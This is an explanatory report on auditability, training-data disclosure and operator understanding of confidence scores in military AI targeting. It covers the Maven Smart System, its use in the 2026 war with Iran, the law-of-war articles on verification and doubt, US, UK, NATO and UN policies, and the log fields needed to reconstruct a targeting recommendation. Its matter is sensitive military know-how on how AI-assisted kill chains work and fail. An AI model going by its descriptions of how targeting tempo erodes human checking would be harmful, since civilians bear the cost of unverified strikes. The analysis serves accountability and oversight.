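# Auditability, Training-Data Disclosure and Operator Understanding of Model Confidence in Military AI

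## How military AI classifies objects and proposes targets

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find and classify objects in satellite images, drone video and other sensor data, and to propose some of them as targets. The models are usually part of a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human input once activated. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill immediately, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Preventing that harm therefore depends largely on what the person knows about the output and whether anyone else can check it.

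People who want tighter control over such models commonly urge three requirements:

- Auditability: a qualified person outside the development team can check how the developers built the system, how it performs and what it did.
- Training-data disclosure: the armed force or its contractor publishes the training data, meaning the labelled examples from which the model learned, wherever security allows.
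- Calibrated confidence information: the operator, who works with the system's output (as distinct from the commander, who approves an attack), receives information about the model's confidence and limits, and the confidence figures agree with how often the model is in fact right.

Auditability, training-data disclosure and operator understanding of model confidence are separate requirements. Operators could understand a model's confidence figures even if the force published none of its training images, and publishing all of them would not ensure that those figures were meaningful.

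### From image to approved target

A hypothetical detector picks out missile launchers among lorries in satellite images. The two look similar from above because both are long, wheeled and often covered by a tarpaulin. If ten of the 1,000 heavy vehicles in a province are launchers, the base rate, or the share of all observed objects that belong to the class sought, is 1%.

A satellite records an image, and software cuts it into tiles. The detector is a neural network, which multiplies and adds each tile's pixel values using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One vehicle might be labelled "launcher, 0.87". The screen shows only the boxes that score above a threshold someone has set. Raising the threshold removes false detections, such as lorries labelled as launchers, but it also hides some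 real launchers from the operator. The score is a product of the network's arithmetic and may not match how often the network is right. If the network is calibrated, outputs scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, but a network can lack calibration entirely.

The system then combines the detection with other data, such as radar, intercepted communications, older images and entries in intelligence databases, a step called fusion. A vehicle shaped like a launcher is more likely to be one if it is beside a known missile garrison than if it is in a haulage firm's yard. But the database can be wrong even when the detector is right, a kind of error at issue in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs the data lineage, the record of where and when a piece of data originated and what anyone has done to it since.

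Errors can also compound at this stage. In the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, describes a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. In the launcher example, a second program that traces vehicle movements might treat the label "launcher" as correct and follow the vehicle back to the haulage yard. The yard would then look like a missile site, making the next lorry to leave it more likely to be labelled a launcher.

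An analyst then turns the fused detection into a target nomination, a file that proposes the object for attack and contains the supporting evidence. Other staff check the identification, compare the location with lists of protected sites and take legal advice. A commander then approves or refuses the nomination. Defense One (2026) describes the last steps at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. The Strategy and Plans Directorate converts a database of targets into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan's guidance to write tasking orders for air units. US policy requires humans to select all targets, but people late in such a process may well be looking at a database entry rather than the picture.

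The known weakness of human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that a human formally in charge of the decision can end up merely approving the system's output, especially when events move fast.

Even a thoroughly checked detector classifies objects by appearance, and a vehicle's appearance may not settle whether anyone may lawfully attack it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells a case from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in targeting. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told NPR that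 they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but even a perfectly calibrated confidence score for "vehicle" would not have shown who was inside.

### Training, test and operational data

To make the launcher detector, people first draw boxes on thousands of images and label each box "launcher" or "lorry". This work is slow. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, thousands of people helped label and curate the data in Maven's early days. During training, the network makes a guess, and software compares it with the human label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats a very large number of times.

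Developers hold back some labelled images as test data, which they don't use to set the weights, and measure performance on those. Operational data are the images, reports and database entries that the system processes in use. They arrive without labels, and nobody knows the right answer at the time. It may never be known, for example after a strike on a remote road.

Even honestly reported performance figures need careful reading. *What is the kill chain*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the ministry's Avengers platform, which works inside the DELTA combat system, identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time across more than 100,000 video streams a month. This figure does not show how many tractors and civilian vans the software also marks as enemy equipment. A detector could achieve a high detection rate by marking nearly everything.

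Any such figure also applies only to the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, gives a real example from an interview with Manson. Maven's vision models were at first trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. They proved of little use when the US tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, and the remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. A launcher detector trained on vehicles on sand may likewise make mistakes with vehicles in snow, and it will still return a label and a score for each. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, though such checks also miss cases. ARI's claim that neither the operator nor the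 system can flag these errors in real time is therefore too strong as a general rule.

Older military software, such as the Aegis system on US warships and the Patriot air-defence system, runs on fixed if-then rules and has no training data to disclose. A hypothetical rule might read: if an object flies faster than a set speed, descends at a set angle and sends no friendly identification signal, then classify it as a hostile missile. An engineer can trace a classification to the line of code that produced it. The launcher detector's rule for telling a launcher from a lorry is instead spread over millions of weights, and it would be hard to identify the ones that encode "erector arm" or "number of axles". Analysts can compute which pixels raised or lowered a score, which helps somewhat. But auditing a learned model relies heavily on tests, because analysts can't tell how it will treat a new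 image by reading the weights and have to run it to find out.

Readable rules did not make the older systems safe. ARI recounts a Patriot accident in the 2003 Iraq war, the second in which a battery fired on a friendly aircraft. After the first, the Army had put launchers on standby so that a human would have to take a deliberate step before any firing. A tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the change of status triggered an automatic engagement. He either did not know or did not remember that it would, although the system's logic was open to its engineers.

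### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented current example is the US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 and first worked with Google, which withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the main partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System, which press reports often conflate. Maven is the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets. The Maven Smart System is the software platform where users see those models' output along with much other information. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes the platform as government-owned and Palantir-developed. CSIS reports from the company's documentation that it runs on Palantir's commercial platform, so government ownership alone does not establish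 which parts an outside auditor could inspect.

Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since. On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. A user can select a detection, compare available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects, all in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this used to take eight or nine systems.

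The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Not all of them choose targets, since the Marines, for instance, now file their situation reports through a Maven application. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025, according to Janes.

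Officials and analysts describe the system's output mostly by volume. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than 2,000 in the first 96, and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in earlier exercises of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. None of these numbers is an error rate, and CSIS offers no accuracy figures to support its conclusion that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Manson takes nearly the opposite view in an interview with GZERO Media (2026), saying that commanders still make the final call but the process beneath them now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check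 is eroding. Outsiders cannot tell which view is right without published error rates.

The platform also contains a large language model, which learned from a huge body of text and can read and write prose. Up to 2026 this was Anthropic's Claude. Manson puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Accounts of what the model does vary. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says it turns intelligence reports into plain language for officers. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, sources familiar with US operations told CNN's Lyngaas that Claude and similar tools flag potential targets for commanders. Summaries and target suggestions fail in different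 ways, so auditors need different tests for each. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow its model's use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude within six months. CSIS found it unclear which model would replace it.

### Auditability and the properties near it

Writers on AI often use transparency, explainability, traceability and auditability interchangeably, though the terms mean different things. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. A system is explainable if someone can state the reasons for a particular output in terms a person understands, and traceable if someone can follow an output back to the data, model version and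 human actions that produced it. Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards. A system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, although both help.

Suppose the launcher detector marks a timber lorry as a launcher with a score of 0.87. The unit has kept the image, the model version, the threshold and the name of the analyst who accepted the detection. The output is traceable because an investigator can reconstruct the whole episode, but it is not explainable because nobody can say why the network mistook logs for a missile. It can still be audited, because the auditor can run the same model version on 500 other pictures of timber lorries and count the mistakes. If the contractor instead supplied a coloured overlay with every detection to show which pixels raised the score, but gave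 no outsider access to the model or the test results, the operator would have a limited explanation and nobody independent could find out whether the detector works.

### Who would receive what

Much of the dispute over the three requirements is about who receives the information. For example, a notice on an operator's screen that the launcher detector does badly in snow is a useful safety warning, but publishing that fact on a public website would help an enemy.

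| Recipient | What the requirements would provide |
|---|---|
| Operator | Confidence scores with a statement of how often such scores proved right, the conditions in which the model fails, and the age and source of the records behind a proposal |
| Commander | The evidence for a nomination, with a note of which parts came from a model and which parts a person verified |
| Internal auditor | The model, the training and test data, and the logs of use |
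| Legislature | Test results, known failure modes and audit findings, in closed session where necessary |
| Allies | Limits and conditions of use for the systems and intelligence they share |
| Public | Training data where security allows, or otherwise descriptions of it, and summaries of audits |

An internal auditor works for the armed force but outside the development team, and so can satisfy auditability as defined above, but outsiders may not believe the result. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share internal audit findings with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as independent. One compromise is to use an auditor cleared to see classified material, who might come from another agency or from outside government. The public would then have to trust the auditor's account of what the files contain.

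ARI similarly proposes requiring developers to complete a standard model card before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would report the tests performed, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. ARI says it is meant to inform the military and Congress. This would share the information far less widely than publication, so the usual objection that publication helps an adversary has less force.

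## What the law of war and defence policies require

The legal case for the three requirements rests on older rules, chiefly those in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, because no treaty on the conduct of war mentions machine-learning models, training data or confidence scores. Defence ministries and alliances have since adopted principles specifically for AI, which are more specific about audits than the treaty but have much less legal force.

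### The argument from the rules on attacks

The legal argument has four premises:

1. People who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57).
2. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one (Article 50).
3. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use (Article 36).
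4. Someone who does not know when a tool errs cannot judge whether a verification that relies on it is sufficient, or how much doubt remains.

If all four hold, a commander who relies on a model needs information about its errors, and the state's legal reviewers need to be able to examine the model. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva that June, makes a version of this argument. If operators cannot see that a model's inferences are unreliable, the organisation writes, the decision-maker applies the law to "a representation of the situation that they have no means of testing".

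The first three premises restate treaty rules. The fourth is a claim about what people need to know, and most of the argument depends on it.

Suppose two commanders each receive a nomination for a vehicle that the launcher detector has marked, and each has a drone free to take a closer look. The first knows that in trials one in three such detections turned out to be a lorry, and sends the drone. The same precaution is feasible for the second, who has never heard of the trials and so has no reason to take it. The second commander takes the label as settled and orders the strike.

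Article 57 does not require a commander to know a source's error rate. Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and commanders have always acted on sources whose error rates nobody has measured, such as informants or a pilot looking down from a cockpit. However, intelligence staff commonly grade the reliability of a source and the credibility of its report, and pass both grades on. A commander needs some comparable basis for weighing a model's output, which might be a measured error rate or simply a warning that nobody has tested the detector in snow.

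The fourth premise also fails where the verification does not depend on the tool. If a reconnaissance team identifies the launcher by eye, the detector's error rate no longer matters. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, relies partly on this kind of checking. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that users compare a system's output with all other reasonably available intelligence and never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. The comparison is useful only if the other source is independent, because a second analyst who consults the same outdated database entry would not catch the error.

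The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. People who rely on a model's output must know enough about its errors to decide what further checking the output needs.

#### The law binds people

Another reply is that the law of war binds people, not software. The ICRC itself takes this position, arguing that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. Article 57 therefore does not oblige anyone to build a calibrated or explainable model, and a force could in principle comply while using an opaque one if it verified every target in some other way.

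But this reply does little to weaken the argument, because a person who must make the legal judgement needs the information to make it. The reply is more relevant to who should receive that information. Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and a commander who approves a nomination may never see the screen that showed the confidence score. If the analyst knows that the detector fails in snow but leaves this out of the file, the commander has to judge the verification without knowing it. The warning therefore needs to be included in the nomination as well as given to operators.

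#### How far "feasible" bends

A later treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with ninety seconds before an enemy missile launches is therefore required to check less than planners who have had weeks to study a building. Defenders of fast, AI-assisted targeting can fairly argue that speed is a military consideration, since a slower check might let the launcher fire.

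Human Rights Watch answers that "feasible" has limits, and that a force that shortens the time for verification by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This is an interpretation of the law, as neither protocol contains an express rule on time pressure that an attacker has created for itself. It is more persuasive for planned attacks, where the attacker sets the pace, than for a response to an enemy who is about to fire.

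Time pressure is a poor reason for withholding information about a model. Developers can measure error rates and record failure conditions before anyone uses the system, and an operator can read a prepared warning in seconds. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, which may well excuse a commander who did not send a second drone. A ministry that never tested its detector would seldom have that excuse, although a force that retrains a model every week during a war could argue that full testing each time was impracticable.

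Operators who know a system's error rate may still not act on it. Human Rights Watch cites +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that nominated people suspected of belonging to Palestinian armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, often confirming only that the target was male, although they were aware that a known proportion of the identifications were wrong. If the account is accurate, the officers had the information required by the fourth premise and still did not verify the nominations adequately. The ICRC recommends that forces sometimes slow down deliberately, a practice it calls tactical patience.

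#### Doubt

Article 50 protects people, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that these objects are not making an effective contribution to military action. Neither article gives a probability at which doubt begins, and a confidence score does not supply one. At Barisha, the vehicle was labelled correctly, but its passengers' status was still disputed.

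States also read the rule differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumptions apply only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that they do not override the duty to protect troops. On this reading, knowing that a detector often mistakes lorries for launchers gives a commander grounds for substantial doubt, but a commander who has not been told may feel none and so never reach the presumption. Article 50 on its own would thus give a force little incentive to inform its commanders, so the duty to find out how a tool performs has to come from Article 57.

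### Whether decision-support software needs a legal review

Article 36 does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". A guided missile is clearly a weapon, but software that recommends targets is harder to classify, because it does not release munitions and a person can ignore its recommendations.

The ICRC argues that software which influences how forces use weapons can count as part of a method of warfare. It says states must review decision-support systems that form part of a weapon system or part of the process by which forces expect to use a weapon system. For the wider range of systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it asks states to consider a review, at a minimum as policy or good practice. The weaker wording suggests that the ICRC considers the legal duty less certain for these systems. The launcher detector would probably fall into the first category,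 because its output goes directly into target nominations.

A state could draw the line elsewhere. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the required information, and that systems which are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not need extensive review. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy that November. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, but a ministry could use the same reasoning to exempt software that finds vehicles in images, since such software is more like a sensor than a gun.

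Human Rights Watch also argues from Article 51, which prohibits attacks using means or methods whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The organisation reasons that nobody can limit effects they cannot anticipate. This argument works well for an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets but is less convincing for decision support. If an analyst accepts a system's misidentification of a lorry as a launcher and a guided bomb hits the lorry, the bomb still went where the commander sent it. The failure was in verifying the target, which Article 57 already covers.

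A legal review is also a limited form of audit. The state reviews its own systems, and Article 36 does not require it to show anyone the result. The review covers the system as it was when the lawyers examined it, but developers may retrain a model many times. The ICRC therefore wants states to update a review whenever a modification changes a system's function or effects. That will be difficult in the United States, where Hegseth has ordered the department to set a schedule for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

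### States outside the Protocol

The United States and Iran signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. The Protocol therefore did not apply as a treaty to the US strikes on Iran in 2026.

Customary international law, which arises from the general practice that states accept as law, fills part of the gap. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the duties to take feasible precautions and to verify targets, and the United States accepts a customary duty of feasible precautions. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt is more contentious. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied in 2015 that custom contained any such presumption. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual is departmental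 guidance, which the department can revise again.

Lawyers also disagree about whether customary international law requires weapons reviews. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s, before the Protocol existed. The argument from verification therefore applies to nearly every armed force, while the argument from Article 36 depends much more on what each state has agreed to.

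### US policy: a principle that survives beside newer orders

The clearest official statement on audits came from the US Defense Department in February 2020, when it formally adopted five ethical principles for AI (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The principle also requires transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

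This principle is broader than traceability as defined above, because it combines records, audits and human understanding. It is also vague, because it does not define "relevant personnel" or "appropriate" and sets no test that an auditor could apply. A program office could arguably satisfy it by giving its engineers good documentation and its operators a short course.

FedScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’* reports that the department reaffirmed the principles in 2021 and added six tenets, on governance, warfighter trust, acquisition, requirements, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. A 47-page plan then assigned tasks and estimated timelines. The tenets are not rules, however. Alissa Czyz directed a review of them by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. She points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's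 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

The ethical principles have had firmer backing for weapons than for other uses of AI. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, required that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the principles and that trained operators find the controls readily understandable. It counted weapons that cue potential targets to an operator as semi-autonomous. It is less clear whether the directive covered a separate intelligence platform whose output somebody later uses to plan a strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

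Two documents changed the policy setting in 2026. One was a strategy memo of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. In it, Secretary Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the heading of responsible AI, he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and told the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive non-statutory requirements.

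The memo does not name or rescind the 2020 principles. Its attack on "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" might conflict with the department's principle that AI be equitable, but it does not directly contradict the traceability principle. The waiver power is a greater threat to traceability, because traceability exists only as department policy, which the board could set aside.

President Trump signed the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It rescinds a Biden-era memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed of adoption. The new memorandum still requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and an AI curriculum that covers the technology's limitations. It defines "controllability" as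 the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. It does not contain the words "traceable" or "audit", and it gives no outside party a right to enforce it.

It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The update remains unconfirmed, so the status of the 2023 provisions on ethical principles and understandable controls does too. The five principles still appear to be in effect. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes them and the six tenets as current in its account of GAO's October review, alongside the strategy that gives priority to speed.

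The department has a more exact traceability rule for AI that helps programmers write and test code, though the rule does not cover models that find targets. An instruction that took effect on 8 September requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that approved AI services must allow designated authorities to audit and monitor their use.

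### NATO, the United Kingdom and the Political Declaration

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, with verification at NATO or national level. The principles are a political commitment that gives allies a common vocabulary but does not entitle one ally to inspect another's model.

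UK policy goes into more detail on understanding. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. It describes absolute transparency about each system's workings as neither desirable nor practicable, but promises as much openness about uses and processes as national security allows. In 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI that turns the policy's principles into duties for defence organisations and their projects. The directive binds them as departmental policy, which the ministry can amend without a vote in Parliament.

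The position British ministers repeat most often is that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The same article describes the Asgard programme, whose new software contracts cover decision support, the "Decide" part of targeting. Decision support already involves humans by design, and the ministry's position does not specify what those humans must know.

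Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that UK defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. Outside critics want firmer rules. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, objects to secrecy and weak safeguards, and War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces introduce AI.

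The most precise international wording is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under it, endorsing states should ensure that methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are transparent to, and auditable by, their own relevant defence personnel. They should also train those who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations and to reduce automation bias. This training provision covers commanders who approve use as well as operators.

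In an official account published by the 315th Airlift Wing, Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, presented the declaration as a basis for common understanding and the exchange of best practices. It is not legally binding and has no expiry date, but its main sponsor now seems less enthusiastic, since the published January 2026 strategy does not mention it. Human Rights Watch faults this and similar initiatives for abstract language about "responsibility" that could obscure existing legal duties. That criticism is a little harsh on the audit clause, which is quite specific about what an auditor should see but leaves every state to audit itself.

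### The United Nations, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch

United Nations General Assembly resolutions on military AI are recommendations to states, and so far they have organised discussion rather than set technical standards. Resolution 79/239 (December 2024) supported the application of international law to military AI, recognised the need for a human-centric approach and asked the secretary-general to collect views. Resolution 80/58 (December 2025) led to the Geneva exchanges in June 2026.

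A separate process on autonomous weapons may produce something stronger. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* cites a UK Defence Journal report that Britain has joined a consensus to prepare an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous systems. Participants have not yet recommended its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The instrument probably would not cover a system that only recommends targets to a human.

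The ICRC's recommendations come closest to a full specification for decision support. Developers should use validated data that represent the place of use, including where civilians live and how they move. Interfaces should let users challenge an output and see how current the datasets are, which is relevant to the launcher detector's older images and database entries. Developers should retest a system after any modification that changes its function, and whenever it performs worse than expected in the field. They should also record the limits of the testing, for example that a system has only worked in simulation, and give that record to users.

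The ICRC wants post-use reviews of both the output and how people responded to it, and a procedure for suspending a faulty system. It does not oppose decision support as such, and argues that well-designed tools may help forces recognise civilians and reduce harm.

Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots demand an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states meet several conditions, including that all systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also asks for common auditing practices and immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force.

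A strict reading of an explainability requirement would exclude detectors that are auditable but not explainable, however well they performed. The ICRC's request that designers maximise explainability is easier for such systems to meet.

### The texts compared

| Text | Audit | Data | Operator understanding | Recipient | Binding force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle, 2020 | Auditable methods and documentation | Auditable data sources | Appropriate understanding | Relevant personnel | Department policy, not statute; not rescinded by name |
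| NATO principles, 2021 | Review and verification by NATO or its members | Sources open to review | Appropriately understandable applications | Not specified | Political commitment; kept in the 2024 strategy |
| UK policy, 2022, and JSP 936, 2024 | Internal assurance | Internal controls | Relevant individuals must understand systems and outputs | Defence staff; the public within security limits | Departmental policy; no statute |
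| Political Declaration, 2023 | By the state's own defence personnel | Data sources transparent to those personnel | Training in capabilities, limits and automation bias | Users, approvers and internal auditors | Not legally binding; no expiry date |
| UN resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | No technical standard | No technical standard | General human-centric approach | States | Recommendations; discussions continue |
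| ICRC submission, 2025 | Legal reviews, retesting, after-action reviews | Reliable, validated and representative | Training, limits of testing, ability to challenge outputs | Users, developers and states | Recommendations, some based on binding law |
| Human Rights Watch demands, June 2026 | Traceability and common auditing practices | No unreliable or unlawfully gathered data | Explainability; speed and scale within users' capacities | Users; wider transparency about use and harm | Advocacy |

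None of these texts calls for armed forces to publish their training data. The US principle and the Political Declaration call for data sources that defence personnel can audit, and an internal or security-cleared auditor could do this without making the data public. Endorsing states also commit to releasing appropriate information about how they implement the declaration, but a general account of their procedures would be enough. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch, which have no military secrets to protect, also ask for sound data but not for public datasets.

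Recent US orders on data are about sharing it within government. The January strategy authorises the release of department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and NSPM-11 calls for joint exchanges of data and models across secure networks. These measures could make internal audits easier, because auditors often struggle to obtain the data, but they do not help researchers outside government.

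The legal argument does not fill this gap. Articles 57 and 50 support informing the people who verify targets, and Article 36 supports giving reviewers access to the system. Publication might indirectly improve both verification and review if outside researchers found errors that the force had missed. But that is an argument about good policy, and a state does not break the rules on attacks by refusing to publish.

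### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is a public body or a private company. The legislators justified it on the grounds that national security is the member states' responsibility and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

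The exclusion removes rules that closely resemble the three requirements. For high-risk civilian systems, the Act requires data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users about accuracy and limitations, and human oversight that takes account of automation bias. Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. A recruitment tool that ranks job applicants would therefore be subject to detailed statutory duties on logs and accuracy, but the launcher detector would be exempt from them all if a company built it only for an army.

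The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the same company sold its detector to a civilian agency for monitoring lorry traffic, the Act could apply to that use. A general-purpose language model on the European market remains subject to the Act's rules for such models even if an armed force is among its customers. The published summary would describe the model's general training content, but an officer would learn very little from it about how reliably the model picks out targets in intelligence reports.

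## Records that allow a targeting recommendation to be reconstructed

Any later inquiry into a targeting error relies on automatic logs. An investigator can use them to reconstruct the episode, establishing what the software and the people around it did. The investigator can also attempt a replay, running the same software on the same inputs to see whether it returns the same output. Replay is a useful check, but it fails in several common situations, so a force can't count on it to recover information it did not store.

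Verma and colleagues list the lack of effective system logs as one obstacle to auditing AI, and report that developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional.

### What to store for each recommendation

CNA, a US research organisation that works for the Navy, has published a detailed list of log contents in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021). The report contains 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, worded so that a program office could turn each one into a contract requirement. The log fields it lists include time stamps, commands received, the identities of the accountable operator and commander, the version of every algorithm, confidence figures and lost data links.

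Stumborg and colleagues wrote for autonomous systems, but the log of a decision-support system needs more information about the person who reviews its recommendations. Their log fields include human decisions, but not what the operator's screen displayed or how long the operator looked at it. The table adds both, using the example of the timber lorry that the hypothetical detector marked as a missile launcher.

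| Item stored | Entry for the timber lorry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, with source and time | Satellite tile, taken at 06:10 | Whether the picture shows a lorry or a launcher |
| Other records consulted, with dates | Database entry listing the yard as a missile store, last observed in 2019 | Whether outdated intelligence supported the label |
| Model version | Detector 4.2 | Which weights to test, and which other detections may share the fault |
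| Settings | Display threshold of 0.80 | Whether a different threshold would have hidden the box |
| Raw score | "Launcher", 0.87 | Whether later software changed the detector's result |
| Screen content | "Launcher, 0.96, known missile site", with no date | What the analyst could have known |
| Reviewer and times | Analyst's identity; file opened at 07:42:10, accepted at 07:42:31 | How much checking was possible |
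| Changes and approvals | Analyst wrote "confirmed launcher"; commander approved at 08:05 | Whether doubt disappeared on the way to the commander |

The raw score and the screen content need to be recorded separately because software may change a score before anyone sees it. Here the fusion step raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96 because of the database entry, and the analyst saw only the higher figure. An investigator who had only the 0.96 might blame the detector for confidence that came from the database.

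The times at which an analyst opened and closed a file set an upper limit on how long the analyst spent checking it. An analyst who had the file open for 21 seconds did not carefully compare it with several older images. A long interval doesn't show that the checking was careful, since the analyst may have been doing something else. The times would still help to confirm or refute claims like the one about 20-second reviews of Lavender's nominations.

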